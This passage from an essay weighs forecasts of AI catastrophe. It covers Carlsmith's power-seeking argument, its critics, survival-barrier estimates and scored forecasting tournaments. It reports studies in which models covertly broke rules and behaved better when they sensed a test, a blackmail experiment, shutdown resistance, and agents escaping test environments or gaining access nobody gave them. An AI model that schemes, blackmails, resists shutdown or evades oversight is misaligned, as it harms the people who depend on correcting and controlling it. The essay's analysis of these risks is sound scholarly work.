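Researchers at OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, studied whether training can stop models from secretly breaking rules or hiding information (Schoen et al., 2025, *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*). Training cut the rate of this behaviour in o3 from 13% to 0.4%. The drop seems to support the view that alignment is manageable, but some of it may vanish outside tests. The trained models recognised more often that they were being tested, and the researchers found that this recognition itself reduced the misbehaviour.

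*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield et al., 2025) criticises this whole area of research, comparing it to 1970s attempts to teach apes language, when researchers who hoped for a striking result read too much into anecdotes. It calls for proper control conditions and less talk of what models "want". The Google DeepMind experiment supports this criticism, because one clearer sentence in the instructions completely changed the result.

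These experiments do support one step in Carlsmith's argument. They show that a model can, without being asked, come to treat an obstacle to its task, including a person, as something to get around. In 2021 that was mostly a theoretical claim.

Such tests don't show how often agents will attempt blackmail in actual use. Suppose one work session in ten million puts an agent in a position like the one in the blackmail test, and the agent attempts blackmail in 96% of those sessions. A company that runs a billion sessions a year would then see 96 attempts. That is far too many, but it is a tiny fraction of what the agents do. To take over the world, the agents would need larger aims than blackmailing one executive, much more ability and a long run of success.

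### From useful power to seized power

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that pessimists haven't justified the larger aims. Thorstad, a philosopher, separates three claims that he thinks people run together:

- Power would help agents with many different goals.
- Many agents will therefore pursue power.
- Many agents will pursue it so far that, if they succeed, humanity permanently loses control.

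He accepts that power is useful, but denies that the rest follows. Money would help him with many of his own goals, yet he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. Agents have several goals. A catastrophe requires an agent that cares so little about everything else that it accepts the loss of human control.

Thorstad argues that a forecast of catastrophe needs more than the claim that AI systems will be misaligned, because misalignment comes in degrees. A system that cares slightly too much about people drinking green tea is misaligned. The standard examples of worse failures involve very simple systems. One program, trained to open chests with keys, learned to collect keys and ignore the chests. Another, meant to minimise the number of dry tomatoes it could see, put a bucket over its head.

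The computer scientist Stuart Russell imagined a superintelligent system that gives everyone tumours to test cancer cures as fast as possible. Thorstad put that plan to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that he describes as far from the best. The model refused, and its reply stated that its goal would be to save lives without causing unnecessary harm. He concludes that modern systems understand what people mean much too well to make the mistake Russell imagined.

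This answers Russell's example better than it answers the worry behind it, because a model can understand human values without reliably acting on them. In the blackmail experiment, some models wrote in their reasoning that blackmail was unethical and then sent the threat.

Other researchers have tried to prove mathematically that agents will seek power. Thorstad focuses on a theorem by Alexander Turner and colleagues (2021), which treats power as the ability to reach valuable states in the future. In a toy version, an agent that is switched off can reach only one outcome, while an agent that stays on can choose among nine others. If someone shuffles the values of the ten outcomes at random, the best one will require staying on nine times in ten. In this sense, keeping options open is best for "most" goals.

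But AI companies try to train systems that people will want to keep, rather than choosing goals at random, so the share of all possible goals that favour staying switched on is a poor guide to the goals real systems will have. The theorem is also about keeping options open, which an agent can do without taking away anyone else's.

Two replies to Thorstad seem fairly strong. First, his last claim is about a wide range of agents, but Carlsmith needs only *some* deployed agents to seek power. Second, only their combined effect has to be disastrous, so with millions of agents at work, a rare flaw could be enough. However, if only a few agents are dangerous, the many others could help people stop them.

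The philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne make the other reply in answering a critic, Rory Svarc, who used an argument like Thorstad's. Svarc pointed out that countries seek power and have conflicting goals without destroying one another. Cappelen and colleagues are sympathetic, but they note that fear of retaliation partly restrains countries, and that this depends on some balance of power. People might be unable to deter a much stronger AI system. They add that an agent has more to gain from resisting if its makers constantly frustrate its goals and plan to replace it than if they leave it in peace.

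Thorstad's criticism still seriously weakens the forecast. Nobody has shown that any AI system seeks power to the degree that a catastrophe requires, and the usefulness of power doesn't establish it. The replies show that a system could do so, which means the probability is above zero, but they don't establish how high it is.

### The trouble with long chains

Some of Carlsmith's readers thought his method made the risk look too small. The AI researcher Nate Soares, in *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, agreed that the risk was at least 5% but called that figure much too low. Splitting a forecast into many steps can produce a low figure because people hesitate to call anything 90% likely. If the right probability for each of six premises is 90%, the right probability for the conclusion is 53%. A cautious forecaster who gives each premise 80% arrives at 26%,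 and more premises would lower her figure further.

It's also hard to judge a premise while fully imagining that the earlier ones have come true. Suppose alignment is equally likely to be hard or easy. If it is hard, each of three steps towards disaster has a 90% chance of happening, and if it is easy, each has a 10% chance. Considered separately, each step has a 50% chance, and multiplying the three gives 12.5%. The correct probability that all three happen is 36.5%, because once the first step has happened, the problem is probably hard and the other steps are likely too.

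Carlsmith discusses these biases in his report. He checked his estimate by rewriting the argument with three premises and again got about 5%, though he admits that by then he was used to his original numbers. He also points out that merging premises can hide how many things have to go wrong. That is a fair defence of splitting up the argument, but it doesn't show that his probabilities for the individual premises are right.

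In *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, Eli Lifland, a forecaster who later co-wrote *AI 2027*, objected to Carlsmith's framing of the question as what has to go wrong for a catastrophe to happen. Lifland would rather ask what has to go right for humanity to reach a state in which a catastrophe is extremely unlikely. A commenter on Carlsmith's Effective Altruism Forum post, *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, similarly complained that a 5% chance of disaster means 95% confidence that there won't be one, which the commenter thought was an awful lot of confidence.

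Whether Carlsmith's estimate is too high depends on which outcome one treats as the default. People are rightly more than 95% confident that most disasters they can describe in detail won't happen by 2070. Carlsmith worries that his scenario is "a very specific way things could go" and that predictions of this type are usually wrong. But if advanced agents are coming, continued human control is also a specific outcome that needs explaining.

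### Four ways to survive

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2025), in *AI Survival Stories*, ask for that explanation. They argue that stories in which humanity survives may be as speculative as stories in which it doesn't, which is the symmetry reply in a philosophy journal. They think humanity's survival depends on at least one of four barriers:

- **Technical plateau:** scientific obstacles stop AI from becoming extremely powerful.
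- **Cultural plateau:** humanity bans the research that would make it so.
- **Alignment:** extremely powerful AI exists, but its goals keep it from destroying humanity.
- **Oversight:** people can reliably detect and disable AI systems that do have destructive goals.

They see a problem with each way of avoiding catastrophe. Money and talent are pouring into AI, which makes a technical plateau less likely. A ban would need the whole world to agree, but every country would gain by breaking it. Powerful AI systems may compete with people for resources and may resist our plans to control them. Oversight has to work almost perfectly, but it relies on people and off switches that can fail.

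The standard for oversight is so high partly because Cappelen and colleagues consider the next few thousand years, whereas Carlsmith stops at 2070. A risk of 0.1% a year compounds to about 63% over a thousand years. Someone could therefore be fairly relaxed about this century and still accept much of their argument.

To estimate the risk, they multiply the chances that each barrier fails, given that the earlier ones have failed. If each has a 50% chance of failing, the probability of destruction is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 6.25%. If each has a 90% chance, it is about 66%, and if each has a 10% chance, it is 0.01%. A ninefold disagreement about every barrier therefore produces a 6,561-fold disagreement about the result.

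Cappelen and colleagues conclude that an optimist has to be unreasonably confident to rule out a significant risk, but the confidence required is lower than that. Each barrier only needs about a 68% chance of holding to get the risk below 1%, which isn't an extreme opinion. Their own example requires somewhat more confidence. Someone who gives the two plateaus together an 80% chance must put the chance that alignment or oversight will work at 75% or more to keep the total risk no higher than 5%.

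The 6.25% also depends on how one counts the barriers. Nobody derived the 50% from evidence, and anyone who split oversight into detecting dangerous systems and disabling them would have to adjust the probabilities to keep the overall estimate the same. The survival method is also a long chain, so people using it may be similarly tempted to multiply too many tentative guesses.

### When one cause defeats every barrier

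As with the defences against phishing, the figure of 0.01% holds only if the barriers fail independently. Suppose there is a 10% chance of a common cause that defeats all four at once. The risk is then 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.0001, or about 10%, a thousand times higher than before. Even a 1% chance of a common cause would raise the risk to about 1%. In both cases, nearly all of the risk comes from the common cause, so making any single barrier stronger would hardly help.

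A race between companies or countries could be such a cause. It makes a ban harder to agree on, leaves less time for alignment work, and tempts everyone to cut back on oversight. Deception by AI systems would also weaken both alignment and oversight, since people check both by watching what the systems do.

It is harder to think of a common cause that would also defeat the technical plateau. A race brings in more money, but money doesn't help if the science is impossible. If the common cause can defeat only the other three barriers, and the plateau still fails independently one time in ten, the risk is about 1% rather than 10%. The plateau is therefore especially important to an optimist's case, but it looks less likely each time AI systems improve.

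Barriers can interfere with one another even without a common cause. Cappelen and colleagues think that governments are most likely to ban AI research after a frightening accident. Good oversight prevents accidents, so it might also prevent the ban. In their example, a safety system stops an AI from destroying a small city in 2030. Nobody is alarmed, research continues, and ten years later a stronger AI gets past the same safety system and destroys everyone.

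Their method can handle all of this in principle, because each probability is supposed to account for the earlier failures. In practice people find that difficult, as they do with Carlsmith's premises. Grossi (2025) argues in *What are the odds?* that even someone with no idea how good the barriers are should expect a higher risk than the simple calculation gives, because of how the barriers are related.

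### A floor and a ceiling

Cappelen and colleagues write that their approach shifts the burden of proof to sceptics of the risk. Their argument doesn't support this strong form of the symmetry reply, because showing that every path to survival has problems doesn't show that destruction is the default outcome. Leonard Dung, in *Estimating the Probability of AI Existential Catastrophe*, gives their work a more modest reading, in which neither side may assume its own view is true until someone disproves it.

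Dung also suggests using the two methods together to set bounds on the risk. Carlsmith's chain leaves out any disaster that doesn't fit his premises, so it tends to underestimate the risk and can serve as a floor. The list of survival stories leaves out any way of surviving that nobody has thought of, so it tends to overestimate the risk and can serve as a ceiling. It may omit, for example, a world in which many powerful AI systems, none fully under human control, keep one another in check. Cappelen and colleagues accept that their figure is a ceiling, but they doubt that they have missed much.

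The floor and the ceiling are only as reliable as the guesses behind them. Both methods give lower answers if we ignore that failures tend to occur together, so a supposed ceiling can be too low. But Dung's suggestion lets people check whether their estimates are consistent. Someone who gives each barrier an even chance gets a ceiling of 6.25% for the next few thousand years. If she also accepts Carlsmith's revised estimate, she has a floor of more than 10% for the years up to 2070 alone. The two methods define disaster slightly differently, but probably not by enough to reconcile these figures, so she will have to revise her estimate for at least one of the barriers or premises.

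## Forecasts about AI that can already be scored

Nobody will be able to check Carlsmith's 5% or the survival estimates of Cappelen and colleagues for decades. But optimists and pessimists have also made predictions about the 2020s, and enough of these can now be scored to show who has been right so far, and about what.

### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. Roughly half of the 169 participants were experts on subjects such as AI, nuclear weapons and pandemics. The rest were superforecasters, people with excellent records on short-term questions, mostly about politics and economics. Participants made their own forecasts, then discussed them in teams and revised them. They could win prizes for explaining their reasoning well.

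The organisers could not reward forecasters in 2022 for being right about 2100, so for questions that ran past 2030 they rewarded people for predicting what the other participants would say, a method called reciprocal scoring. The hope is that the best way to guess what other careful people will conclude is to work out the answer yourself. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor doubted that this works for extinction from AI, because evidence is so scarce that extra effort may not bring anyone closer to the truth.

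Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the Institute, gives these medians:

| Forecast | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI kills over 10% of humanity within five years, by 2100 | 2.13% | 12% |
| AI leaves fewer than 5,000 people alive, by 2100 | 0.38% | 3% |
| AI leaves fewer than 5,000 people alive, by 2030 | 0.0001% | 0.02% |

The experts thought extinction by 2100 was about eight times as likely as the superforecasters did. Different views about how soon advanced AI will arrive explain only a little of this gap. In a follow-up survey, the organisers asked participants to assume that by 2070 AI would be able to replace human labour cheaply and completely, or would change the world as much as that would. Among those who answered, the superforecasters' median for extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the experts' rose from 2% to 6%, so the gap shrank from ninefold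 to sixfold. Most of the disagreement was therefore about what advanced AI would do once it existed. Sceptics in the tournament argued, for example, that an AI would have little reason to go to the great effort of killing millions of people in remote places. Others answered that an AI might kill them without hunting them down, by making the planet uninhabitable while pursuing another goal.

Four months of argument hardly changed anyone's mind. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, suggest that participants looked for evidence to confirm their existing views, and did so more freely on questions about the distant future, where nobody would prove them wrong. The participants most worried about AI made especially extreme forecasts about the long run but not about the short run. They also overestimated how worried everyone else was.

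There are reasons to distrust the experts' higher estimates. About 42% of the experts had attended a meetup of effective altruists, a movement in which many people worry about AI, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. The experts who best predicted other people's answers gave much lower estimates of the chance of extinction, with a median of 0.24%, but there were only five of them. The superforecasters were better overall at predicting other people's answers, but Hadshar notes that they did so by predicting one another, which may only mean that they already knew one another's opinions.

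Estimates of very small probabilities also depend on how the question is asked. A reader of the Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* pointed out that in a survey of the general public, people put the chance of extinction about a million times lower when they answered in odds rather than percentages. An employee of the Institute replied that the effect was probably smaller for the tournament's participants, who were more used to thinking about such questions. That seems likely, but an effect a thousand times smaller could still account for the whole gap between the two groups.

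### How the near-term answers came out

The tournament also included questions about the next few years, and by mid-2025 the Institute knew the answers to 38 of the 172 questions. It published the scores in *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* Four of the questions were about what AI systems would be able to do. The table shows the probability each group had given to the actual results.

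| What happened | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI's score on MATH, a set of competition maths problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| AI's score on MMLU, a set of exam questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| AI's score on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI, the superforecasters more than the experts. On average, the superforecasters had given the actual outcomes a probability of 9.7%, and the experts had given them 24.6%.

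The experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters in both AI and climate technology, which made their forecasts more accurate for AI but less accurate for climate. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, when the superforecasters had expected $4.50 and the experts $3.50. Machines that take carbon dioxide directly out of the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, when the superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million. Over all the resolved questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. The experts' better results on AI therefore don't show that they understood it better, or that we should prefer their 3% to the superforecasters' 0.38%.

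Forecasters were too cautious about test scores, which a company can improve in its own laboratory, and too hopeful about hydrogen and carbon capture, which somebody has to build, pay for and run. This pattern fits Narayanan and Kapoor's view that technology moves quickly in the laboratory and slowly outside it, though a couple of climate questions is not much evidence.

Individual forecasters, expert or not, failed to beat two trivial rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. The Institute explains that many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen, or about quantities that change slowly. The median of everyone's answers was much more accurate than individual forecasts. It may have done slightly better than predicting no change, but it didn't beat extending the trend.

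The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between people's accuracy on the near-term questions and their estimates of long-term risk. This is the most important finding for the dispute about catastrophe.

### Still too slow in 2026

The Institute now also runs a regular panel of experts, superforecasters and members of the public. It still finds that people underestimate AI, although they have had several years to learn from their mistakes.

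In late 2025 the panel's median expert predicted that the best AI system would solve 14% of a set of hard programming problems in 2026, and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. In *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*, the Institute concluded that the median expert was substantially underestimating progress. The percentages make the improvement look bigger than it was. A reader pointed out that the set had only 15 problems, so GPT-5.2 had solved five. Earlier models had solved just one each, but together they had solved three different problems.

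AI also progressed faster than forecasters expected in the spring of 2026. METR measures the longest software tasks that AI systems can complete reliably, with length defined as the time a human expert would need. On 20 April the record was 1.5 hours at 80% reliability. The median expert surveyed expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and the median superforecaster expected 3.5. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Mythos at 3 hours and 6 minutes, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). The record rises in jumps because it changes only when METR tests a new model, but most of the progress expected by December had happened by early May.

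The panel has been revising its views upwards. In mid-2025 the superforecasters' most common guess was that by 2040 AI would rank as a "technology of the decade", like credit cards. Nine months later their most common guess was "technology of the century", like electricity. This is a large change, but Narayanan and Kapoor were already comparing AI to electricity.

### A scenario from 2021

Daniel Kokotajlo took a different approach from the tournament. In August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, he published "What 2026 Looks Like", a history of the coming five years. He wrote it year by year, asking each time what would most plausibly follow from the year before. This is mostly a forecast from mechanism. Kokotajlo could draw on the trend that larger language models had been more capable, but the story depends on what companies and governments would do with such models and why.

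In his story, companies soon train very large models on images as well as text and turn them into chatbots, which people find entertaining but unreliable. Investors pour money into products that mostly don't work yet. By 2024 the US and China are using export controls and tariffs to fight over computer chips. In 2025 AI matches human experts at Diplomacy, a board game of negotiation and betrayal, and in 2026 AI assistants finally become useful.

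Narayanan and Kapoor call Kokotajlo's technical predictions accurate. Some of his predictions were wrong because progress came sooner than he expected. For example, Meta's program Cicero was playing Diplomacy at a human level by November 2022, about three years earlier than he predicted.

They think his forecasts about society were less accurate. He expected AI-powered propaganda and censorship to divide the internet into rival territories, each with its own approved opinions, but it hasn't split up that way. He also thought enthusiasm for chatbots would be fading by 2024 because most people who wanted one would already have one, but the number of users kept growing quickly.

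The praise for the technical half of Kokotajlo's scenario is more convincing because it came from his opponents. But plenty of people wrote down their expectations in 2021, and this scenario became famous because it turned out well. With enough scenarios, one would look impressive even if nobody had any skill. Kokotajlo's next predictions are a better test because people were already watching when he made them.

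### The grade AI 2027 received

Kokotajlo and his co-authors at the AI Futures Project published "AI 2027" in April 2025. In this scenario, AI surpasses the best human programmers in March 2027 and then speeds up AI research so much that superintelligence follows by the end of the year.

AI 2027 included predictions for 2025, which its authors checked in early 2026. On the measurable ones, they estimated that progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace, and they later raised the estimate to about 75%. At 65%, a development expected to take a year would take about eighteen months, and at 75% it would take sixteen.

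The forecast put the programming milestone 23 months after publication. At 65% of the predicted pace, it would take 35 months and arrive in early 2028, and at 75% it would take 31 months and arrive in late 2027. By this measure the forecast was too fast but not wildly wrong, and it missed by far less than most people in 2025 would have guessed.

However, this arithmetic assumes that one pace applies throughout. In the scenario, progress is gradual at first and becomes extremely fast after AI starts to do AI research, which had barely begun in 2025. The grade therefore covers only the gradual part. Someone who expected steady progress and someone who expected an explosion might have written much the same account of 2025.

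The forecasters also graded themselves. They chose which quantities to count and how to combine them, so another judge might have reached a different figure. In their favour, they published a result that showed they were wrong in the direction their critics had predicted. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that by August their expected dates had become slightly earlier again. Their main milestone is now the point when a leading AI company would rather fire its human programmers than give up using AI for coding. This is fairly concrete, although no company is likely to test it directly.

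### Are people near the limit?

Narayanan and Kapoor have made few predictions that anyone could score soon, because they expect the big changes to take decades. Their clearest short-term predictions are in their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They predict that AI will not be able to "meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly if the humans work in teams and have simple automated tools. They make the same prediction about persuading people to act against their own self-interest.

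Both predictions come from an argument about irreducible error, which is the error that remains after a forecaster has taken account of everything knowable. Chess involves no chance, so a machine that calculates further ahead than a person can keep getting better. An election depends partly on chance events that nobody can foresee, and more intelligence can't remove the error they cause. Narayanan and Kapoor think trained people are already close to this limit.

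The Brier score, which is the squared difference between the probability someone gives and what happens (1 if the event occurs, 0 if it doesn't), makes the argument precise. If the true probability of an event is *p* and the forecaster says *f*, her expected score is

*p*(1 − *p*) + (*f* − *p*)<sup>2</sup>

and lower is better. Only the second part is her fault. Suppose the true probability is 30% and she says 40%. Her expected score is 0.21 + 0.01 = 0.22. A perfect forecaster would still get 0.21, so a superintelligence could improve on her by less than 5%.

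Alexander, replying for the AI Futures Project, agrees that some forecasting error is irreducible but sees no reason for the limit to fall exactly at human ability. He notes that the best human performance keeps improving. In 1980, people would have thought professional pundits were the limit. Then the psychologist Philip Tetlock identified superforecasters, and later the website Metaculus found better ways to combine many people's forecasts. Alexander adds that humans did not evolve to make accurate probability forecasts. He concedes that Narayanan and Kapoor chose a good example, since forecasting is more likely than most skills to be near its limit.

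The argument is weakest in its use of the formula's "true" probability, which depends on what a forecaster could know. If 30% of a large group of events will happen, someone who can't tell the events apart can do no better than to forecast 30% for each, which scores 0.21. A better-informed forecaster might be able to divide the events into two halves, one in which 10% will happen and one in which 50% will. She can score 0.17, so part of the error that looked irreducible came from the first forecaster's lack of information.

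AI may be good at reducing this kind of ignorance. In *Tetlock Among the Machines* (Telling the Future, 2026), a forecaster who works with the AI forecasting company Preseen estimates that AI can do in half an hour the research that would take him a week. For one question, Preseen's agent read Amharic election results on the website of Ethiopia's election board. For another, it followed the Vatican's newsletters for news of the Pope's travel plans.

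Some evidence also suggests that forecasting can't improve much. A 2010 study co-written by Daniel Reeves found that prediction markets beat simple statistical models by only 3% on sports and 6% on film revenues. The simple models may already have captured nearly everything predictable. Alexander replies in Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* that small percentage gains can reflect real skill. In sports, the market's advantage over the better model was half as large as the benefit of knowing how good the two teams were. Sports leagues also deliberately keep results uncertain so that people will watch. He puts the chance that AI will far surpass the best humans at forecasting at about 70%.

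### AI forecasters against people

When Narayanan and Kapoor made their prediction, the best human forecasters were clearly ahead. They aren't any more.

In November 2025 Stadie, Kang and colleagues (2025), at the investment firm Bridgewater, reported that their AI system had equalled superforecasters on ForecastBench, a test run by the Forecasting Research Institute. In February Metaculus (2026) reported that its professional forecasters were still ahead of AI, and projected that AI would pass them by mid-2027. In July Alexander estimated in Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* that the very best human forecasters still had a narrow lead, which might last another six months. But the same month the Forecasting Research Institute published *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. On 5 September an AI system became the first to win the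 Metaculus Cup, a contest with hundreds of entrants. Other AI systems came second and fifth, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*.

These results are weaker than they look. In *Not So Fast*, the company Good Judgment criticizes ForecastBench for comparing the latest AI systems with forecasts that people made in 2024. The Institute has to estimate statistically how those people would do on today's questions, and the estimate becomes less reliable each month. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has a financial interest in disputing the results.

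A bigger problem is that some ForecastBench questions come from prediction markets, and forecasters can see the market's current price, which is already a decent forecast. In *The Copier Line*, the pseudonymous critic Dominus (2026) calculated that 442 of the 527 forecasters on the leaderboard had done worse than if they had copied the price. After allowing for the number of comparisons, Dominus found that none, including the superforecasters' median, had reliably beaten it. If an AI system and a superforecaster both give forecasts close to the market price, their scores will be similar whether or not they are equally skilled.

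ForecastBench isn't mainly about geopolitics either. Besides market questions, it has questions generated automatically from databases that track conflicts, economic statistics or share prices, according to Epoch AI. The Metaculus Cup avoids some of these problems, but Telling the Future describes such wins as more like exhibition matches than strict head-to-head contests. A single season also leaves a lot of room for luck.

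The prediction has held so far, at least as worded. Nobody has shown that AI forecasts geopolitical events meaningfully better than a trained human team with good tools. Matching people doesn't refute the prediction, and both sides should have expected AI to do that at some point. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument implies that AI will then level off, while Alexander's implies that it will probably keep improving, so the next couple of years will be much more informative than the last two.

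It would help to define "meaningfully" before then. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that their predictions need some care to make precise, and that they aren't sure how much to allow for minor human failings such as poor calibration. It would also help to specify which tools the human team may use. If the team may use an AI forecaster, it can copy the AI's answers and never do much worse, so no result could count against the prediction.

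### Persuasion and self-interest

The persuasion prediction has held up less well. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (June 2026), Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI was more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money. Debaters and canvassers are trained humans, and a nearly threefold advantage is meaningful.

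But Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction was only about persuading people to act against their self-interest. They had already applied this limit in their 2025 essay, when discussing an earlier experiment in which an AI system tried to get people to give up a £20 bonus to charity. They objected that people often give to charity voluntarily, and the same objection applies to the canvassing result. Taken literally, the prediction is still untested, and it will be hard to test, because few ethics boards would approve a study that tries to persuade people to do themselves serious harm.

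Their argument for the prediction is harder to defend than the prediction itself. If people were close to the limit of what persuasion can achieve, a machine shouldn't be able to raise three times as much money. A plausible reply is that people resist much more strongly when their own interests are at stake. But then their resistance protects us, whether or not human persuaders are near a natural limit, and that leaves open how much of it a better persuader could overcome.

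The narrow wording also leaves out cases that matter for keeping AI under control. A worker who relaxes a security rule because an AI system gave her a good reason doesn't believe she is acting against her own interests, and most fraud victims don't realize they did so until later.

### Capabilities and society

People who expected slow change have done badly at forecasting what AI systems can do. Superforecasters, who are trained to start from how often things have happened before, gave AI's actual achievements less than a one-in-ten chance. Kokotajlo, who reasoned about causes, did much better in 2021. "AI 2027" predicted faster progress than occurred, missing the pace by a quarter or a third, while the panel's median expert expected AI to take five years to reach a programming score that it reached within weeks. The questions were different, so this comparison is rough. Forecasting from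 precedent didn't fail entirely, since a simple trend line matched the tournament's combined forecast. The mistake may have been to use the world's usual rate of change as the precedent when AI's own recent record was available.

Historical precedent has been a better guide to AI's social effects. Social predictions were Kokotajlo's weak point, and workers and firms have so far adopted AI at a pace that wouldn't have surprised someone who had studied the adoption of computers or electricity. But Narayanan and Kapoor wrongly assumed that AI companies would take basic precautions.

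It is unclear how much this supports the forecast of catastrophe. Carlsmith's first premise, that people can build advanced agents, is the kind of claim on which pessimists have a good record. His later premises are predictions about society: whether companies deploy dangerous systems anyway, and whether people correct the problem before it grows. Forecasters who reasoned from mechanism have a poor record on such predictions, and optimists have a mixed one.

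### Why the scores say little about catastrophe

All of this rests on very few results. The four AI questions in the 2022 tournament amount to fewer than four independent tests, because rapid progress in language models would improve their performance on maths, exams and reading together. A forecaster who was right about one would probably have been right about the others, so a single lucky guess could explain several correct forecasts.

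Rare events pose a deeper problem. Before the tournament started, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) warned in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that such contests are poorly suited to existential risks, because it takes so long to find out who was right and there are few good short-term substitutes. Narayanan and Kapoor similarly argue that an excellent record on elections would be no reason to believe a forecaster who announced, without evidence, that aliens would land within a year.

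Narayanan and Kapoor use two hypothetical forecasters to show that you can't tell much from a good record about how well someone forecasts rare dangers. The two differ only in that one never gives a probability below 1%. If true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the better forecaster's average Brier score is about 0.167, and the other's is worse by only about 0.0000003. Because the gap is so small, Narayanan and Kapoor think it would take around a trillion forecasts to tell the two apart.

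The figure of a trillion questions assumes that the two forecasters answer different questions, so one of them may get easier ones. If both answered the same questions, most of this luck would cancel out, and a rough calculation gives something like a hundred thousand questions instead. That is still far too many to be practical, since the largest tournament on existential risk has resolved 38.

Track records are better at exposing probabilities that are too low than ones that are too high. Under the logarithmic scoring rule, a forecaster who gives an event a probability of zero receives an infinite penalty if it happens, which no later success can offset. Narayanan and Kapoor think this may encourage unsure forecasters to report the higher end of their range, although they admit that forecasters may not respond to a penalty so far in the future. If the event were human extinction, nobody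 would be left to apply the penalty.

AI forecasters won't get around these problems soon. In Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander reports that they now equal or beat top humans on ordinary questions. But they did significantly worse about a year earlier when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them on conditional questions, which ask how likely one thing is if another happens first. Experts Alexander spoke to think they still trail the best people on these. Every premise of Carlsmith's argument after the first is a conditional question.

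The tournament's experts put the chance of extinction at 3%, and its superforecasters put it at 0.38%. If two hundred planets were each about to develop AI under the same conditions as ours, the experts would expect about six extinctions and the superforecasters about one, so a count would usually show which group was closer. With only one planet, even the outcome won't settle the question, because both groups think humanity will probably survive.

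## Whether precedent deserves more credit than mechanism

We can't yet tell from track records whose long-range forecasts to trust, so people often judge the reasoning behind them. Narayanan and Kapoor forecast from precedent. They predict slow change because they expect AI to turn out as similar past cases did. Carlsmith forecasts from mechanism, which means he starts from causes. If one kind of reasoning were generally better, that would settle a good part of the dispute.

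### Four forecasts compared

| Forecast | Starting evidence | Extrapolation step | What would refute it | Results so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI spreads slowly | Electricity and computers took decades to change how people work | From tools that people must fit into their work to AI that could do much of the fitting itself | AI does a large share of the work in most industries within a few years | AI assisted 6.3% of US working hours in mid-2026, up from 4.1% in late 2024 |
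| Institutions adapt in time | Steamboats and other dangerous industries became safer under regulation | From repeated accidents that society survived to harm it may be unable to reverse | Governments and companies see a danger coming, have time to act, and still let it cause a disaster | States passed disclosure laws and companies paused some training, but no American regulator has a published safety test that new models must pass |
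| Advanced AI stays controllable | Ordinary security methods work on systems weaker than their overseers | From weaker systems to systems that may be better than their overseers at hacking and deception | Agents repeatedly get past controls that a company has properly switched on | Agents broke out of test environments in 2026, though OpenAI could still shut down the ones that attacked Hugging Face |
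| Misalignment causes a catastrophe | Agents exceed their authority, and some models resist shutdown in experiments | From breaking rules during a task to seeking power on a huge scale against resistance | Much more capable agents work for many years with wide access and don't seek power | Agents have gained access that nobody gave them, but nobody has seen one seek power on a large scale |

Both optimists and pessimists reason from precedent and from causes. Optimists argue mostly from causes when they claim that AI can be controlled, and pessimists use precedent whenever they extend the trend in AI's abilities. The hard question is which kind of reasoning to trust when the two lead to different conclusions.

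The forecasts also differ in how soon evidence could refute them. A few years of very rapid adoption would refute the forecast of slow spread. Carlsmith's forecast runs to 2070 and gives catastrophe a fairly small probability, so decades without a catastrophe would be consistent with it. This is a weakness, but any forecast that gives a distant event a small probability shares it, including an optimist's forecast of 0.1%.

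### What precedent includes

A builder can estimate how long a new kitchen will take by adding up the time for plumbing, wiring and tiling, which might come to three weeks. Or she can look at her last twenty kitchens, which took about six weeks each. The second estimate is probably better because it includes delays that nobody puts in a plan, such as late deliveries or a plumber being ill.

Forecasts from precedent have the same advantage. The forty years that American factories took to electrify include the effects of a world war and new immigration laws, and no engineer in 1882 would have put either into a model. (This cuts both ways, since some of those accidents of history may have no equivalent for AI.)

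Precedent also gives people some protection against persuasive explanations. Jones, Trofimov and colleagues (2026), in *Can Evidential Pluralism mitigate bias and motivated reasoning?*, quote the philosopher Miriam Solomon, who points out that explanations of how a treatment works are typically incomplete but often look complete. Each step seems to follow from the one before, and the reader doesn't notice the other processes that could interfere. A reader who can't find the flaw in such an explanation can still check how often similar explanations have turned out to be right.

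Arguments in the AI debate are long and the people making them are clever, so a reader may reasonably doubt a detailed story about AI taking over the world even if she can't say what is wrong with it. But she should be just as suspicious of a neat explanation of how liability law and monitoring will keep everything under control.

### What precedent leaves out

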